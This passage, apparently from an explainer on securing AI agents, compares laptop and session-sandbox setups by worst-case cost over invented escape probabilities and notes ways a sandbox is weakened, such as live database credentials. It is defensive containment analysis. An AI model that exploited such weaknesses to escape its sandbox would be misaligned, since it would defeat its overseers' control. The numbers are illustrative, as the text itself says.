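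Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The table applies this method to escape probabilities between 0.02 and 0.2 and values of p between 0 and 0.1, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

| Setup | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with readable keys | 185 | 185 |
| Laptop with keys outside the container | 8.6 | 41 |
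| Session sandbox, with a broad key stored at the provider | 5 | 14 |
| Session sandbox, with only a narrow token | 5 | 5.3 |

The session sandbox compares better in the worst cases, even if the provider stores a broad key. But the ranges are also invented, and they omit some ways of weakening a sandbox. For example, a sandbox that holds the password to a live database and has a permanent link to the database's network would total at least 185 at both ends of the range.
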